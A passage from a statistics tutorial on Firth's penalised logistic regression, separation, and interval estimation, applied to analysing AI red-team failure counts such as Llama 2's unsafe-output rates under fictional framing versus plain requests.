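The lower limit depends somewhat on the penalty but stays between 4.3 and 10, while the upper limit could be almost anything. The first row is the ordinary profile interval, which needs no penalty and has no upper end. It is a reasonable summary of these data, but standard software can have trouble computing it. When Rusch and colleagues used R to compute the profile interval for the fee's coefficient in the lake survey, it returned a lower limit of −25.6 and a missing value for the upper limit, even though everyone who paid the fee had visited the lake. They also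 point out that the usual theory behind the likelihood-ratio test doesn't apply when the estimate is infinite.

Real studies show the same instability. In the study of bowel purgatives, Šinkovec and colleagues computed the penalised profile interval before and after the first failure of a purgative that had until then always worked. The upper limit for its coefficient fell from 6.8 to 2.64 (from about 900 to 14 as an odds ratio), and the lower limit fell from −0.01 to −0.62. For omnivorous birds compared with seed-eating ones, the upper limit fell from 7.06 to 2.91 after more birds were added to the data, while the lower limit fell only from −0.02 to −0.05.

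A report on the Llama 2 data should therefore emphasise the lower limit, which is that the framing multiplied the odds of an unsafe output by at least about 5.6. If it also prints 5,700, it should say that the penalty determined that number. *On Logit Confidence Intervals for the Odds Ratio with Small Samples* (Agresti, 1999) goes further and recommends extending the interval to infinity in the appropriate direction when a cell is empty, because such data are consistent with arbitrarily large effects.

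Whether a coefficient's maximum likelihood estimate is plus or minus infinity depends on which cell is empty. It is minus infinity if prompts with the feature never produced an unsafe output but baseline prompts did. In that case, the data determine the upper confidence limit and the penalty determines the lower one.

### How often the intervals contain the true value

Most published simulations support the profile interval when effects are moderate. In 2002, Heinze and Schemper judged penalised likelihood-ratio tests and profile intervals "often preferable" to Wald tests and intervals. Larger studies have since measured the intervals' coverage.

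Van Smeden and colleagues used 90% intervals. In their scenarios with almost no separation, the average coverage of Firth's profile interval was between 90.0% and 90.3%, and coverage never exceeded 91.2% in any one of them. The scenario with eight observations is more relevant here because 5.8% of its datasets were separated. Coverage there was 91.9%, so the interval was slightly wider than necessary. Its average width was 4.3 on the log-odds scale, so the upper limit for the odds ratio was typically more than 70 times the lower limit.

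The 72 scenarios of Šinkovec and colleagues are closer to red-teaming. When the outcome rate was 25%, the 95% profile intervals had average coverage of 95.5%, and only 1 of the 36 scenarios differed from 95% by more than simulation noise would explain. When the rate was 10%, average coverage was 96.0%, and 9 of 36 scenarios differed by that much, generally because the intervals were too wide. Tests of a feature with no effect gave false positives 3.6% of the time instead of 5%. With 80 observations and a rate of 10%, the test had so little power that it detected even a true odds ratio of 16 only about as often as it would give a false positive. A wide interval that includes an odds ratio of 1 is therefore poor evidence that a feature has no effect.

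*Tuning in ridge logistic regression to solve separation* (2020) reports a similar pattern. Coverage of Firth's profile interval was above the plausible range in 11 of 54 fitted models, with a maximum of 97.9%, and never below it. Profiling alone doesn't guarantee adequate coverage, since the coverage of profile intervals fell as low as 27% and 19% for two versions of ridge regression, which uses a different penalty and tunes its strength to the data.

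In *Inferential tools in penalized logistic regression for small and sparse data*, Siino, Fasola and Muggeo compared six kinds of interval under Firth's penalty, using 5,000 simulated datasets per scenario. They preferred the score interval, which is based on the slope of the penalised log-likelihood at each hypothesised value, to the likelihood-ratio interval. The results below are for 20 observations, a binary feature and a true coefficient of 1.5.

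| Interval | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 98.4% | 5.60 |
| Wald, corrected standard error | 96.2% | 4.49 |
| Penalised profile | 97.6% | 6.10 |
| Score | 95.5% | 4.33 |

Siino and colleagues argue that the Wald interval has a worse reputation than it deserves because software uses the wrong variance formula. Their correction accounts for how the penalty changes the curvature of the log-likelihood. In the running example, it only reduces the standard error from 1.47 to 1.44.

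The score interval for the running example is 4.4 to 435. It is shorter mainly because it excludes large odds ratios, which helps if the true value is moderate. Siino and colleagues tested coefficients only up to 1.5, which is an odds ratio of 4.5. If the true rate were 0.04% for plain requests and 30% for framed ones, the odds ratio would be about 1,000. Fifty plain requests would then almost certainly produce no unsafe outputs, and an interval ending at 435 would miss the true value.

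*Best estimator for bivariate Poisson regression* (2021) is more critical of Firth's method. It compares intervals for the ratio of two groups' event rates, using counts of events instead of 0/1 outcomes. The Wald interval and the version of Firth's likelihood-ratio interval that works with an empty group both had poor coverage. The study recommends the ordinary likelihood-ratio interval in almost all scenarios. Counts of rare unsafe outputs behave much like these event counts, so the warning partly applies to them. But in Agresti's simulations with ten trials per group, the ordinary likelihood-ratio interval also had coverage below 92% for 17% of the pairs of true rates.

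### Effects that no finite interval can reach

Kosmidis and Firth prove that Wald and penalised profile intervals fail for some true values. A design with a fixed number of trials has finitely many possible outcomes. With 50 trials in each of two groups, there are 51 × 51 = 2,601 possible pairs of counts. Firth's method gives a finite interval for each pair, so the intervals' upper limits have a maximum. If the true odds ratio is above that maximum, every possible interval misses it and the coverage is zero. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% increases the maximum, but it stays finite. For this design, the maximum is about 545,000 for the Wald interval and 3.2 million for the profile interval.

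SAS's *The LOGISTIC Procedure* contains a simulation in which every Firth profile interval missed the true value. The simulation used 1,000 datasets of 100 observations with a true coefficient of 16, an odds ratio of about 8.9 million. The largest upper limit for the odds ratio was 111,317. The smallest lower limit was 10.4, so all the intervals correctly indicated a large effect. Exact logistic regression, an alternative to Firth's method, always gave an infinite upper limit on these data.

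Coverage breaks down well before the true odds ratio reaches the largest possible limit, because the results that produce that limit almost never occur. Agresti examined the interval that adds ½ to every cell, which current versions of logistf report as the Wald interval for a table like the running example. With ten trials per group, its coverage was good up to a true odds ratio of about 11 and sometimes very poor above 55.

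For the running example's design, we can calculate coverage directly by adding up the probabilities of all results whose intervals contain the true value. The true rate for framed requests is 30% throughout.

| True rate, plain requests | True odds ratio | Wald coverage | Penalised profile coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42 | 92% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 428 | 91% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 4,285 | 0% | 77% |
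| 0.001% | 42,857 | 0% | 0% |

The proof applies to both intervals, but the profile interval keeps its coverage up to much larger effects, which is a good reason to prefer it. It still loses coverage if a feature's true effect is enormous, and a true odds ratio in the thousands is quite possible for a model that almost never complies with plain requests. In nearly all the misses in the last two rows, the true odds ratio is above the upper limit, so a claim that it is at least as large as the lower limit would still be correct.

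### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

The bootstrap is a popular way to get an interval without a formula. The analyst draws many new datasets with replacement from the observed trials, refits the model to each, and takes the middle 95% of the estimates. It works if the resampled datasets vary about as much as repeated experiments would.

Bootstrap resamples don't reflect the uncertainty about an empty cell. All 50 plain requests in the Llama 2 data produced safe outputs, so every resample of them also contains 50 safe outputs, and the maximum likelihood estimate of the framing coefficient is always infinite. Firth's method gives a finite estimate for each resample, but the fitted odds of an unsafe output for plain requests are always 1/101. Only the number of unsafe outputs from framed requests varies, usually between 9 and 22, which gives an interval of about 23 to 80 for the odds ratio.

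That narrow interval leaves out the main source of uncertainty, the true failure rate for plain requests. Rates of 5% and 0.1% are both compatible with the data, but they imply odds ratios of 8.1 and 428, both far outside the interval. Running more resamples doesn't help, and resampling all 100 trials together instead of within each group only adds some variation in the group sizes.

The parametric bootstrap, which simulates new datasets from Firth's fitted rates, is only a partial improvement. The fitted rate for plain requests is 0.98%, so about 39% of the simulated datasets contain at least one unsafe output from a plain request, which brings the lower end down. But the fitted odds for plain requests cannot fall below 1/101, so the upper end stays near 80.

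A single unsafe output in the nearly empty cell doesn't solve the problem either. If one of 50 plain requests had produced an unsafe output, about 36% of resamples would leave out that trial and be separated, even though the original data would overlap. Discarding those resamples because the fit failed removes the largest estimates and makes the upper limit too low.

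## Does the penalised model also give correct failure probabilities?

Readers of a safety report usually care more about failure rates, and how many percentage points a feature adds to them, than about odds ratios. A fitted logistic regression gives a failure probability for every trial, which is enough to calculate both the rates and the increases. But Firth designed his correction for the coefficients, and when failures are rare it makes the fitted probabilities too high on average.

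### How much too high

The size of the error follows from Firth's equation for the intercept. The intercept's column contains a 1 for every trial, so the equation is $\sum_i\{y_i - p_i + h_i(\tfrac12 - p_i)\} = 0$. Dividing by the number of trials $n$ and rearranging gives

$$\bar p - \bar y = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i\left(\tfrac12 - p_i\right),$$

where $\bar p$ is the average fitted probability and $\bar y$ is the observed rate. The maximum likelihood equation has no leverage term, so its average fitted probability equals the observed rate.

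With Firth's method, the average fitted failure rate exceeds the observed rate by less than $k/(2n)$, where $k$ is the number of coefficients including the intercept, because the leverages $h_i$ add up to $k$ and $\tfrac12 - p_i$ is always below ½. For the Llama 2 data the limit is 2/200, or one percentage point. The average fitted rate is 15.7% and the observed rate is 15%, so the excess is 0.7 points.

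With 20 coefficients and 1,000 trials, the limit is again one percentage point, which matters much more when failures are rare. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 trials produced unsafe outputs. The pseudo-trials add another 10 unsafe outputs and 10 safe ones, so the average fitted rate is about 20/1,020, or 1.96%, nearly twice the observed 1%. *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (Puhr, Heinze and colleagues, 2021) gives this approximation, which is exact if all trials have the same leverage.

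The excess, as a share of the observed rate, is roughly the number of coefficients divided by twice the number of unsafe outputs, so extra trials reduce it only if they produce more unsafe outputs. If the outcome is common, the model can underestimate the rate instead. The regressions in *Please Reach Out* each have 45 coefficients and 840 responses, so their average fitted referral rates can be up to 2.7 percentage points too high for chatbots that seldom refer users, or too low for those that usually do.

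The error also affects comparisons between groups. Zhang, Liu and Chu (2025) prove in *Bias reduction in g-computation for covariate adjustment in randomized clinical trials* that the same equation holds within each arm of a clinical trial, because the treatment has its own coefficient. In a red-team regression, it holds separately for the trials with and without any on-off feature. The pull toward ½ is usually stronger on the group whose rate is further from ½, which brings the two rates closer together. For Llama 2, the plain rate rises from 0% to 0.98% and the framed rate only from 30% to 30.4%.

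### Two corrections

Puhr and colleagues propose two ways to make the average fitted rate match the observed one. One, FLIC (Firth-type logistic regression with intercept correction), keeps Firth's estimates for every coefficient except the intercept, which it re-estimates by maximum likelihood.

FLAC, the version with an added covariate, changes the enlarged dataset behind Firth's method.

1. Fit Firth's regression and record each trial's leverage $h_i$.
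2. Stack three copies of the data: the real trials with weight 1, the same trials with weight $h_i/2$, and the same trials with reversed outcomes and weight $h_i/2$.
3. Add a column that is 0 for the real trials and 1 for the pseudo-trials.
4. Fit an ordinary logistic regression to the stacked data, and set the new column to 0 when predicting.

Without step 3, the result would be Firth's estimate. The extra column lets the pseudo-trials have their own overall rate of about one half, so they no longer raise the average predicted probability for the real trials. The pseudo-trials still keep the coefficients finite, as long as the real data contain both safe and unsafe outputs.

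Here is what each method gives for the running example.

| Method | Plain request | Fictional framing | Average | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rates | 0% | 30% | 15% | 30 points | infinite |
| Firth | 0.98% | 30.4% | 15.7% | 29.4 points | 44 |
| FLIC | 0.92% | 29.1% | 15% | 28.2 points | 44 |
| FLAC | 0.76% | 29.2% | 15% | 28.5 points | 54 |

Both corrections correct the average fitted probability, but they move the difference between the groups slightly further from the raw 30 percentage points. FLIC lowers the log-odds of both groups by the same amount, about 0.06, which reduces the framed group's rate by more than a percentage point but hardly changes the other group's rate, already below 1%. FLIC therefore doesn't help an evaluator here who mainly wants the difference. If a dataset has no unsafe outputs, both corrections set every fitted probability to zero,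 because the average has to match the observed rate.

Puhr and colleagues tested the methods in 45 simulated scenarios with 1,000 datasets each. Every dataset had ten features and 500, 1,400 or 3,000 observations, with event rates from 1% to 10%. The average fitted rate from Firth's method was up to 19.4% too high in relative terms. This largest excess occurred with 500 observations, an event rate of 5% and features with no effect, where the approximation above also gives 19.4%. With 3,000 observations and an event rate of 1%, the excess was still about 18% because there were only about 30 events.

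The corrections also made predictions for individual observations more accurate. Compared with Firth's method, FLAC reduced the root mean squared error by up to 23.4% and FLIC by up to 16.2%. FLIC leaves the feature coefficients unchanged, while FLAC adds a little bias to them but makes them less variable. Puhr and colleagues slightly prefer FLAC. However, separation occurred in at most 4 of the 1,000 datasets in any scenario, and Puhr and colleagues excluded those datasets, so their results are good evidence about rare outcomes but provide almost no evidence about separated data.

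An evaluator who only wants the overall failure rate in the data can count the failures. The corrections are useful for predictions about particular combinations of features, especially those with few trials.

### From predictions to a risk difference

The risk difference is the difference between two failure rates. If red-teamers used a feature more often on some topics than on others, the raw difference mixes the effect of the feature with the effect of the topic. A regression can adjust for this by averaging its predictions, a procedure statisticians call standardisation or g-computation.

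1. Fit the regression with the feature of interest and the other features.
2. Pretend that every trial had the feature, leave its other features as they are, and average the predicted probabilities.
3. Pretend that no trial had the feature, and average again.
4. Subtract the second average from the first.

In the invented example with role play and a warning in the system prompt, half of the 40 trials had the warning. Firth's fitted failure rates with role play are 95.9% without the warning and 41.1% with it, which average 68.5%. Without role play, they are 22.9% and 0.9%, which average 11.9%. The risk difference for role play is therefore 56.6 percentage points, compared with a raw difference of 60. Firth's odds ratio for role play is about 79.

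The running example has nothing else to adjust for, so the risk difference is the difference between the two fitted rates. If the penalty adds $a$ to each cell, this difference is $15/(50+2a)$.

| Weight $a$ | Fitted plain rate | Risk difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 29.9 points | 216 |
| 0.5 (Firth) | 0.98% | 29.4 points | 44 |
| 1 | 1.9% | 28.8 points | 22.7 |

The odds ratio changes almost tenfold while the risk difference changes by about one point, because 0.2% and 1.9% are close as probabilities but their odds differ by a factor of nearly ten. An interval for the risk difference is also easy to get with Newcombe's method, which combines separate intervals for the two rates and gives a 95% interval of 17 to 44 points if the trials are independent. The choice of grader matters far more than the penalty, because the raw difference is 48 points with the keyword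 filter and zero with the fine-tuned classifier.

Because the risk difference is stable, it can hide large relative differences between small failure rates. If the true failure rate on framed requests is 30%, rates of 0.1% and 0.001% on plain requests both give a risk difference of 30 points after rounding, although one model fails on plain requests a hundred times as often as the other. That could matter a great deal for a model with millions of users, and it is one reason the choice of scale for a report needs separate thought.

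### Evidence from small clinical trials

Statisticians have recently tested Firth's method for estimating risk differences in small clinical trials, where separation is also common. Zhang and colleagues simulated trials with 60 to 180 participants, true response rates of 25% and 60%, and up to ten covariates, which correspond to the other features in a red-team regression. With Firth's method, the standardised risk difference was too small on average, and the error grew with fewer participants or more covariates, but the confidence intervals had better coverage than those based on maximum likelihood. For the ratio of the two rates, coverage with Firth's method was worse in small samples with many covariates.

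Firth's method reduces bias in the coefficients, not in the probabilities. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the model is correct, the standardised rates from maximum likelihood have no first-order bias, even though the coefficients do. Firth's method removes the first-order bias from the coefficients but introduces it into the standardised rates.

Their remedy is to predict only the outcomes that were not observed. To estimate the failure rate with role play, for instance, an analyst would use the actual outcomes of the role-play trials and predict what would have happened in the other trials if they had used role play. The predictions use coefficients adjusted to remove the penalty's effect on the average. In the simulations, this removed most of the bias.

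*On the use of G-computation in small randomized controlled trials* (Alene, Van Lancker and Vansteelandt, 2026) corrects the predictions separately in each trial arm. After Firth's regression, a second logistic regression takes the first model's predictions as a starting point and estimates only an intercept and a treatment effect. The average prediction in each arm then equals the observed rate in that arm. With 100 participants, the average error was at most 0.6 percentage points for true differences between arms of 11 to 13 points.

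Their 95% confidence intervals did much worse, with coverage of 91% for 5 covariates but only 64% for 40. A model with many covariates fits its own data too closely, which makes the standard error too small because it depends on how far the outcomes are from the predictions. When Alene and colleagues predicted each part of the data from a model fitted to the rest, coverage was 92% to 94%, though they used a different penalty.

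Correcting each arm separately in the running example would return the fitted rates to exactly 0% and 30%, a risk difference of 30 points. Because the data are separated, the second regression would need an infinite coefficient to produce those rates. This does no harm if the analyst reports only the rates, but no finite odds ratio can produce fitted rates that match both groups in these data.

*Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* compared ten methods on simulated trials of 30 to 150 participants, with 50,000 trials in each of 45 scenarios. One method averaged the predictions of a Firth regression with the FLIC correction. When there was a real effect, this was the only method with a noticeable bias, towards zero, but it also had the lowest root mean squared error. Its intervals had coverage close to 95%. In the smallest samples, its false positive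 rate was below the nominal 5% and its power was low.

The study also found that separation caused by the covariates hardly affected the risk differences from ordinary maximum likelihood. This makes sense because the fitted probabilities approach sensible limits even when the coefficients diverge. Separation caused by the treatment was more serious and often led to too many false positives. The response rate in the control arm was 20% in every scenario, and the study leaves rates near zero to future work, so it offers only limited reassurance to an evaluator comparing a 30% failure rate with one near 0%.

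### What zero failures in fifty tries rule out

Firth's fitted rate is easy to misread when a group has no unsafe outputs. The 0.98% for plain requests is a point estimate, and much higher rates are also compatible with the data. If the true rate were 3%, all 50 outputs would still be safe 22% of the time.

A more useful number is the exact upper bound, the highest failure rate that the data don't reject. A one-sided 95% bound is the failure probability $p$ at which $n$ independent trials have a 5% chance of producing no failures:

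$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 50 trials the bound is 5.8%. Taking logarithms gives $n\log(1-p) = \log 0.05 \approx -3.00$. For small $p$, $\log(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the bound is approximately $3/n$. This approximation, called the rule of three, gives 6% for 50 trials and is always slightly higher than the exact bound.

| Safe outputs, no failures | Firth's rate for the group alone | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
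|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5% | 25.9% | 30% |
| 50 | 0.98% | 5.8% | 6% |
| 300 | 0.17% | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.017% | 0.10% | 0.1% |

Firth's rate for a group on its own is $0.5/(n+1)$, so the bound is about six times as high in all but the smallest groups. The gap can be much wider if the regression also uses data from other groups. In the role-play example, Firth's fitted rate for the ten trials with a warning and no role play is 0.9%, but the upper bound from those trials alone is 25.9%. The low fitted rate depends on the assumption that the warning changes the log-odds by the same amount with and without role play, and ten trials are too few to test that.

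Puhr and colleagues describe how to get an interval for a fitted probability from ordinary regression output. The analyst recodes the features so that the combination of interest is 0 on all of them, refits the model, and converts the intercept's interval into probabilities. For plain requests to Llama 2, the penalised profile interval runs from 0.008% to 6.4%. The upper end is close to the exact two-sided limit of 7.1%. The lower end is above zero only because of the penalty, since 50 safe outputs are compatible with a rate of zero.

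The exact bound holds even when some requests are more difficult than others. If their failure probabilities average $\bar p$, the chance of no failures is at most $(1-\bar p)^n$, so the bound applies to the average. It does require independent trials, and trials that share a request or a template may provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

Upper bounds also let evaluators include models that a regression would leave out. Bonás and colleagues dropped three models from their regression because none had taken a harmful action in 6,480 trials. If those trials were independent, the bound for each model would be 0.046%, or about one in 2,200. For 95% confidence that all three bounds hold, the evaluators can replace 0.05 with 0.05/3 in the formula, which raises each bound to 0.063%.

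*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces the zero-failure bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and uses the same reasoning to plan evaluations. By the formula above, ruling out a failure rate of 0.001% or higher with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 outputs with no failures.

Below the bound, a run of safe outputs barely distinguishes one small rate from another. Kaur considers 520 safe outputs, one for each request in AdvBench, from which Nguyen and colleagues took their 50. That result is about 14 times as probable at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, so it is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as probable at 0.05% as at 0.1%. Kaur also points out that such a rate depends on how the evaluators elicit and score the outputs as well as on the model. The bound of 5.8% for Llama 2 therefore applies only to single, plainly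 worded requests like the 50 tested, at the same sampling settings. All three graders counted zero failures on those requests, so all three give the same bound.

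## When is another estimator better than Firth's?

Many other penalties also keep the estimates finite when data are separated, and some methods use no penalty. On the Llama 2 data, Firth's odds ratio is 44, while the alternatives give values from 14 to 127. The choice can matter even more on large datasets with rare failures, because Firth's estimate can have the wrong sign there.

### Log-F, Cauchy and normal priors

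The simplest alternatives give each coefficient its own prior $\pi$, centred at zero, and maximise

$$\ell(\beta) + \sum_j \log \pi(\beta_j).$$

The intercept usually gets a flat prior, which adds nothing to the sum, or a very weak one.

Sander Greenland and Mohammad Ali Mansournia recommended log-F priors in 2015. The log-F($m,m$) prior adds

$$\log\pi(\beta) = \frac{m\beta}{2} - m\log(1+e^{\beta}),$$

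apart from a constant. This is the log-likelihood of $m$ extra trials, half of them unsafe, whose log-odds are $\beta$. An analyst can therefore use ordinary software and add one row per feature, with a 1 for that feature, a 0 for everything else including the intercept, and $m/2$ outcomes of each kind. The prior is also easy to state in words. Log-F(1,1) gives a 95% probability that the odds ratio is between 1/648 and 648, and log-F(2,2) narrows this to between 1/39 and 39.

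Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008), in *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models*, recommend a Cauchy prior with scale 2.5:

$$\log\pi(\beta) = -\log\left\{1 + (\beta/2.5)^2\right\}.$$

"A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models" (Gelman et al., 2008) proposes a Cauchy prior with scale 2.5 for each coefficient except the intercept. A change of 5 in log-odds moves a probability from 1% to 50%, and effects much larger than this are rare. A prior worth half a success and half a failure is close to a bell-shaped distribution with scale 2.5, and the Cauchy's longer tails also allow an occasional very large coefficient. The method centres on-off features and rescales other inputs to a standard deviation of 0.5. The intercept gets a Cauchy prior with scale 10, which allows the rate for an average trial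 to be as low as one in a billion.

With the Cauchy prior on the framing coefficient and a flat prior on the intercept, the coefficient's posterior distribution for Llama 2 has no finite mean, so an analyst has to report the mode or the median. Because the data are separated, the likelihood doesn't decrease as the coefficient grows without limit and the intercept falls to match, which leaves the posterior with an upper tail as heavy as the prior's. Giving the intercept the Cauchy prior of scale 10 makes the mean finite, because very large framing coefficients then require intercepts that the prior makes improbable. *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* (2015) examines these priors on separated data.

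A normal prior on $\beta$ with mean 0 and variance $1/\lambda$ adds $-\lambda\beta^2/2$ to the log-likelihood. Ridge regression uses the same penalty, but its users usually choose $\lambda$ from the data.

### Why tuned ridge penalties fail

The standard way to choose $\lambda$ is cross-validation. The software leaves out one trial, predicts it from a model fitted to the others, repeats this for every trial, and picks the $\lambda$ that gives the best predictions overall. *To tune or not to tune* (Šinkovec, Heinze and colleagues, 2021) uses two datasets of 100 observations that differ in a single outcome to show how badly this method can fail.

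| | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Events without the feature | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Events with the feature | 9 of 80 | 9 of 80 |
| Tuned $\lambda$ | 0.000001, the smallest allowed | 100, the largest allowed |
| Tuned ridge coefficient | no usable value | 0.06 |
| Firth coefficient | 1.70 | 0.55 |
| Coefficient with a fixed normal prior | 1.54 | 0.65 |

In the first dataset, a model with no penalty perfectly predicts all 20 observations that lack the feature, so shrinkage only makes those predictions worse. Cross-validation therefore removes the penalty, even though the estimate is infinite without one. In the second, the unpenalised model makes a severe error when the single event is left out, because it gives that event a probability of zero. Cross-validation avoids this error by shrinking the coefficient almost to zero. The Llama 2 data resemble the first dataset, because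 all 50 plain requests are easy to predict without a penalty.

The problem is general. In 72 simulated scenarios, Šinkovec and colleagues found that the tuned values of $\lambda$ were mostly negatively correlated with the best ones. A normal prior fixed in advance did much better, and it also had clearly lower error than Firth's method for the coefficient of interest. The prior gave a 95% probability to odds ratios between ¼ and 4 for a one-standard-deviation change in a feature. The feature of interest had a standard deviation of 0.4 and true odds ratios of only 2.8 and 8, so both effects fell comfortably inside that range. The effect of a red-team feature with a true odds ratio of 400 would fall outside it.

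*Tuning in ridge logistic regression to solve separation* proposes choosing the ridge penalty $\lambda$ by minimising an estimate of the coefficients' mean squared error instead of the prediction error. This criterion always gives a positive $\lambda$. The estimate needs finite starting coefficients, which come from Firth's method, and the procedure averages the chosen $\lambda$ over bootstrap samples. In small datasets with many correlated features, the resulting ridge estimator had lower error than Firth's method. It is a reasonable choice if the features are highly correlated, though it takes much more work than a fixed prior or Firth's method.

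### Centring the median

Firth's method reduces the average error of the log odds ratio. Median bias reduction aims instead for an estimate that is equally likely to be above or below the true value. For a model with one parameter, *Median bias reduction of maximum likelihood estimates* shows that this means adding one sixth of the log information to the log-likelihood, where Firth adds one half. A single group with $y$ unsafe outputs in $n$ trials then has a fitted rate of

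$$p = \frac{y+\tfrac16}{n+\tfrac13}.$$

With more parameters, the method adjusts the equations for the coefficients directly. *Mean and median bias reduction* (2021) points out that these equations no longer correspond to any penalised likelihood, so the estimate has no penalised profile interval. Simulations suggest that the estimates are always finite, whereas this has been proved for Firth's method.

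The two methods' bias corrections also carry over to different quantities. Kosmidis, Kenne Pagui and Sartori (2018) explain in *Mean and median bias reduction in generalized linear models* that median centring still holds when a single coefficient is expressed on a different scale. If the estimate of a log odds ratio is equally likely to be too high or too low, so is the estimate of the odds ratio. But median centring doesn't carry over to differences between coefficients, such as a comparison of two languages when English is the baseline. Firth's reduction of average bias carries over to such differences but not to the odds ratio.

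On the Llama 2 data, median bias reduction gives an odds ratio of about 127, nearly three times Firth's. With so few failures, neither method's estimate is equally likely to fall above or below the true odds ratio. If the true rates were 1% for plain requests and 30% for framed ones, Firth's estimate would be too low in 67% of experiments of this size, and the median bias-reduced estimate in 40%. For both methods, the result depends mostly on whether any of the 50 plain requests produces an unsafe output. The theory behind median bias reduction treats outcomes as continuous and ignores the jump in the estimate that a single unsafe output can cause.

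### Exact conditional regression

Exact conditional logistic regression avoids large-sample approximations. Gosho, Ohigashi and colleagues (2023), in *Bias in Odds Ratios From Logistic Regression Methods With Sparse Data Sets*, include it in their review of methods for sparse data, along with Firth's method and Bayesian priors. It treats the total number of unsafe outputs as fixed and asks how they would divide between the groups. If there are 15 in total and the true odds ratio is $\psi$, the chance that $t$ of them come from framed requests is

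$$P(T=t) = \frac{\binom{50}{t}\binom{50}{15-t}\psi^{t}}{\sum_{u=0}^{15}\binom{50}{u}\binom{50}{15-u}\psi^{u}}.$$

The intercept has dropped out, so it needs no prior. All 15 came from framed requests. If the framing had no effect, the probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction would be about 0.00002.

The value of $\psi$ that makes the observed result most probable is still infinite, so software usually reports a median-unbiased estimate, the $\psi$ at which a result this extreme has a probability of one half. Here it is 29, with a 95% interval from 4.6 to infinity. The estimate of 127 approximates a median-unbiased estimate, and the large gap between the two shows how poorly the approximation works with an empty cell.

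With more features, the method also fixes the number of unsafe outputs for each of the other features, or the sum of a feature's values over the unsafe outputs if it isn't on-off. This works for a few categorical features. With a continuous feature such as prompt length, often no dataset except the observed one has the same sum, so the method has nothing to estimate from. The computation can also become very slow.

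### Accepting the infinite estimate

Charles Geyer proposed in 2009 to keep the infinite estimate and calculate how small the coefficient could plausibly be.

1. Find the separating weights, for instance with a linear program.
2. Set aside the trials that the infinite coefficients predict perfectly, and fit an ordinary regression to the rest.
3. Move the coefficients back from infinity until the outcomes of the trials set aside would have a probability of only 5%.

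For Llama 2, step 2 leaves the framed requests, which have a rate of 30%. Step 3 raises the rate for plain requests to its exact upper bound of 5.8%, which gives an odds ratio of 6.9. The one-sided 95% interval is therefore 6.9 to infinity. This simple version ignores the uncertainty in the 30%. The exact conditional method accounts for that uncertainty and gives a one-sided lower limit of 5.9.

These limits can rank features even when all the estimates are infinite. Nguyen and colleagues obtained counts of 1, 15 and 25 against zero, for which the limits are 0.33, 6.9 and 16. The first result is therefore compatible with no effect, which is harder to see from Firth's estimate of 3.1.

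### Seven odds ratios from the same data

The table shows each method's results for the Llama 2 data, with a flat intercept where the method allows one. The last column shows the results if there had been 5,000 plain requests instead of 50, still with no unsafe outputs.

| Method | Fitted number of unsafe outputs, 50 plain requests | Odds ratio | Odds ratio with 5,000 plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|
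| Normal prior, $\lambda = \tfrac12$ | 1.32 | 14 | 500 |
| Log-F(2,2) | 0.91 | 21 | 1,900 |
| Exact, median-unbiased | – | 29 | 2,900 |
| Log-F(1,1) | 0.48 | 42 | 4,100 |
| Firth | 0.49 | 44 | 4,400 |
| Cauchy, scale 2.5 | 0.36 | 57.5 | 10,400 |
| Median bias reduction | 0.17 | 127 | 12,700 |

With the weak intercept prior that Gelman and colleagues recommend, the Cauchy estimate falls from 57.5 to 53.

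The methods disagree because each fills the empty cell with a different fraction of an unsafe output. For the separate priors, one can calculate this fraction from the slope of the prior. At the peak, the equation for the intercept requires the fitted number of unsafe outputs to equal 15, and the equation for the framing coefficient $b_1$ requires $15 - 50p_1$ to cancel the slope of the log prior. Together they give

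$$50\,p_0 = -\frac{d\log\pi(b_1)}{db_1}.$$

For a large coefficient, the right-hand side is close to $m/2$ under a log-F prior. With $m=1$ this is about half an unsafe output, so log-F(1,1) nearly agrees with Firth's method. Under a normal prior the right-hand side is $\lambda b_1$, so the pull towards zero gets stronger as the coefficient grows. Under a Cauchy prior it is $2b_1/(6.25+b_1^2)$, so the pull gets weaker as a large coefficient grows further.

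All of these fractions fit the data well. Even at the normal prior's fitted rate of 2.6%, 50 plain requests would produce no unsafe outputs about 26% of the time. The data therefore can't distinguish between odds ratios of 14 and 127, and the number an analyst reports depends partly on the choice of method. The choice would hardly matter if plain requests had produced some unsafe outputs. For Vicuna, with 16 unsafe outputs against 12, the normal, log-F, Cauchy and Firth odds ratios are all between 1.44 and 1.47.

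More safe outputs can widen the gap between the estimates. With 5,000 plain requests, the largest is 25 times the smallest, up from 9 times. But the extra trials improve the lower limit, which would rise from 6.9 to about 715 with Geyer's method.

### When Firth's estimate has the wrong sign

Suppose red-teamers use a feature in only 10 trials, none of which produces an unsafe output. The other 100,000 trials produce 100. If the feature makes any difference in these data, it is in the safe direction. But Firth's method in effect adds half an unsafe output and half a safe one to each group, which gives an odds ratio of

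$$\frac{0.5/10.5}{100.5/99{,}900.5} \approx 47.$$

By this estimate, the feature multiplies the odds of harm by 47. The Wald p-value is about 0.01, so a table of results would mark the feature as significant. The penalised likelihood-ratio test is more conservative, with a p-value of about 0.09, but it isn't reliable protection. If there were a million other trials, still with 100 unsafe outputs, its p-value would be about 0.02.

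*Separation and Rare Events* (Beiser-McGrath, 2020) describes this problem in political science, where datasets often follow pairs of countries over time and contain tens or hundreds of thousands of observations but very few wars. One dataset has 62 wars among 454,814 observations of pairs in which at least one country lacked nuclear weapons, and no wars among 805 observations of pairs in which both had them. Adding half a war to the count for nuclear pairs makes their fitted rate about 4.5 times as high as the rate for the others. In another dataset, of about 370,000 observations, no new sanctions coincided with a war, yet Firth's method estimated a significant positive effect of sanctions on the risk of war, with and without control variables.

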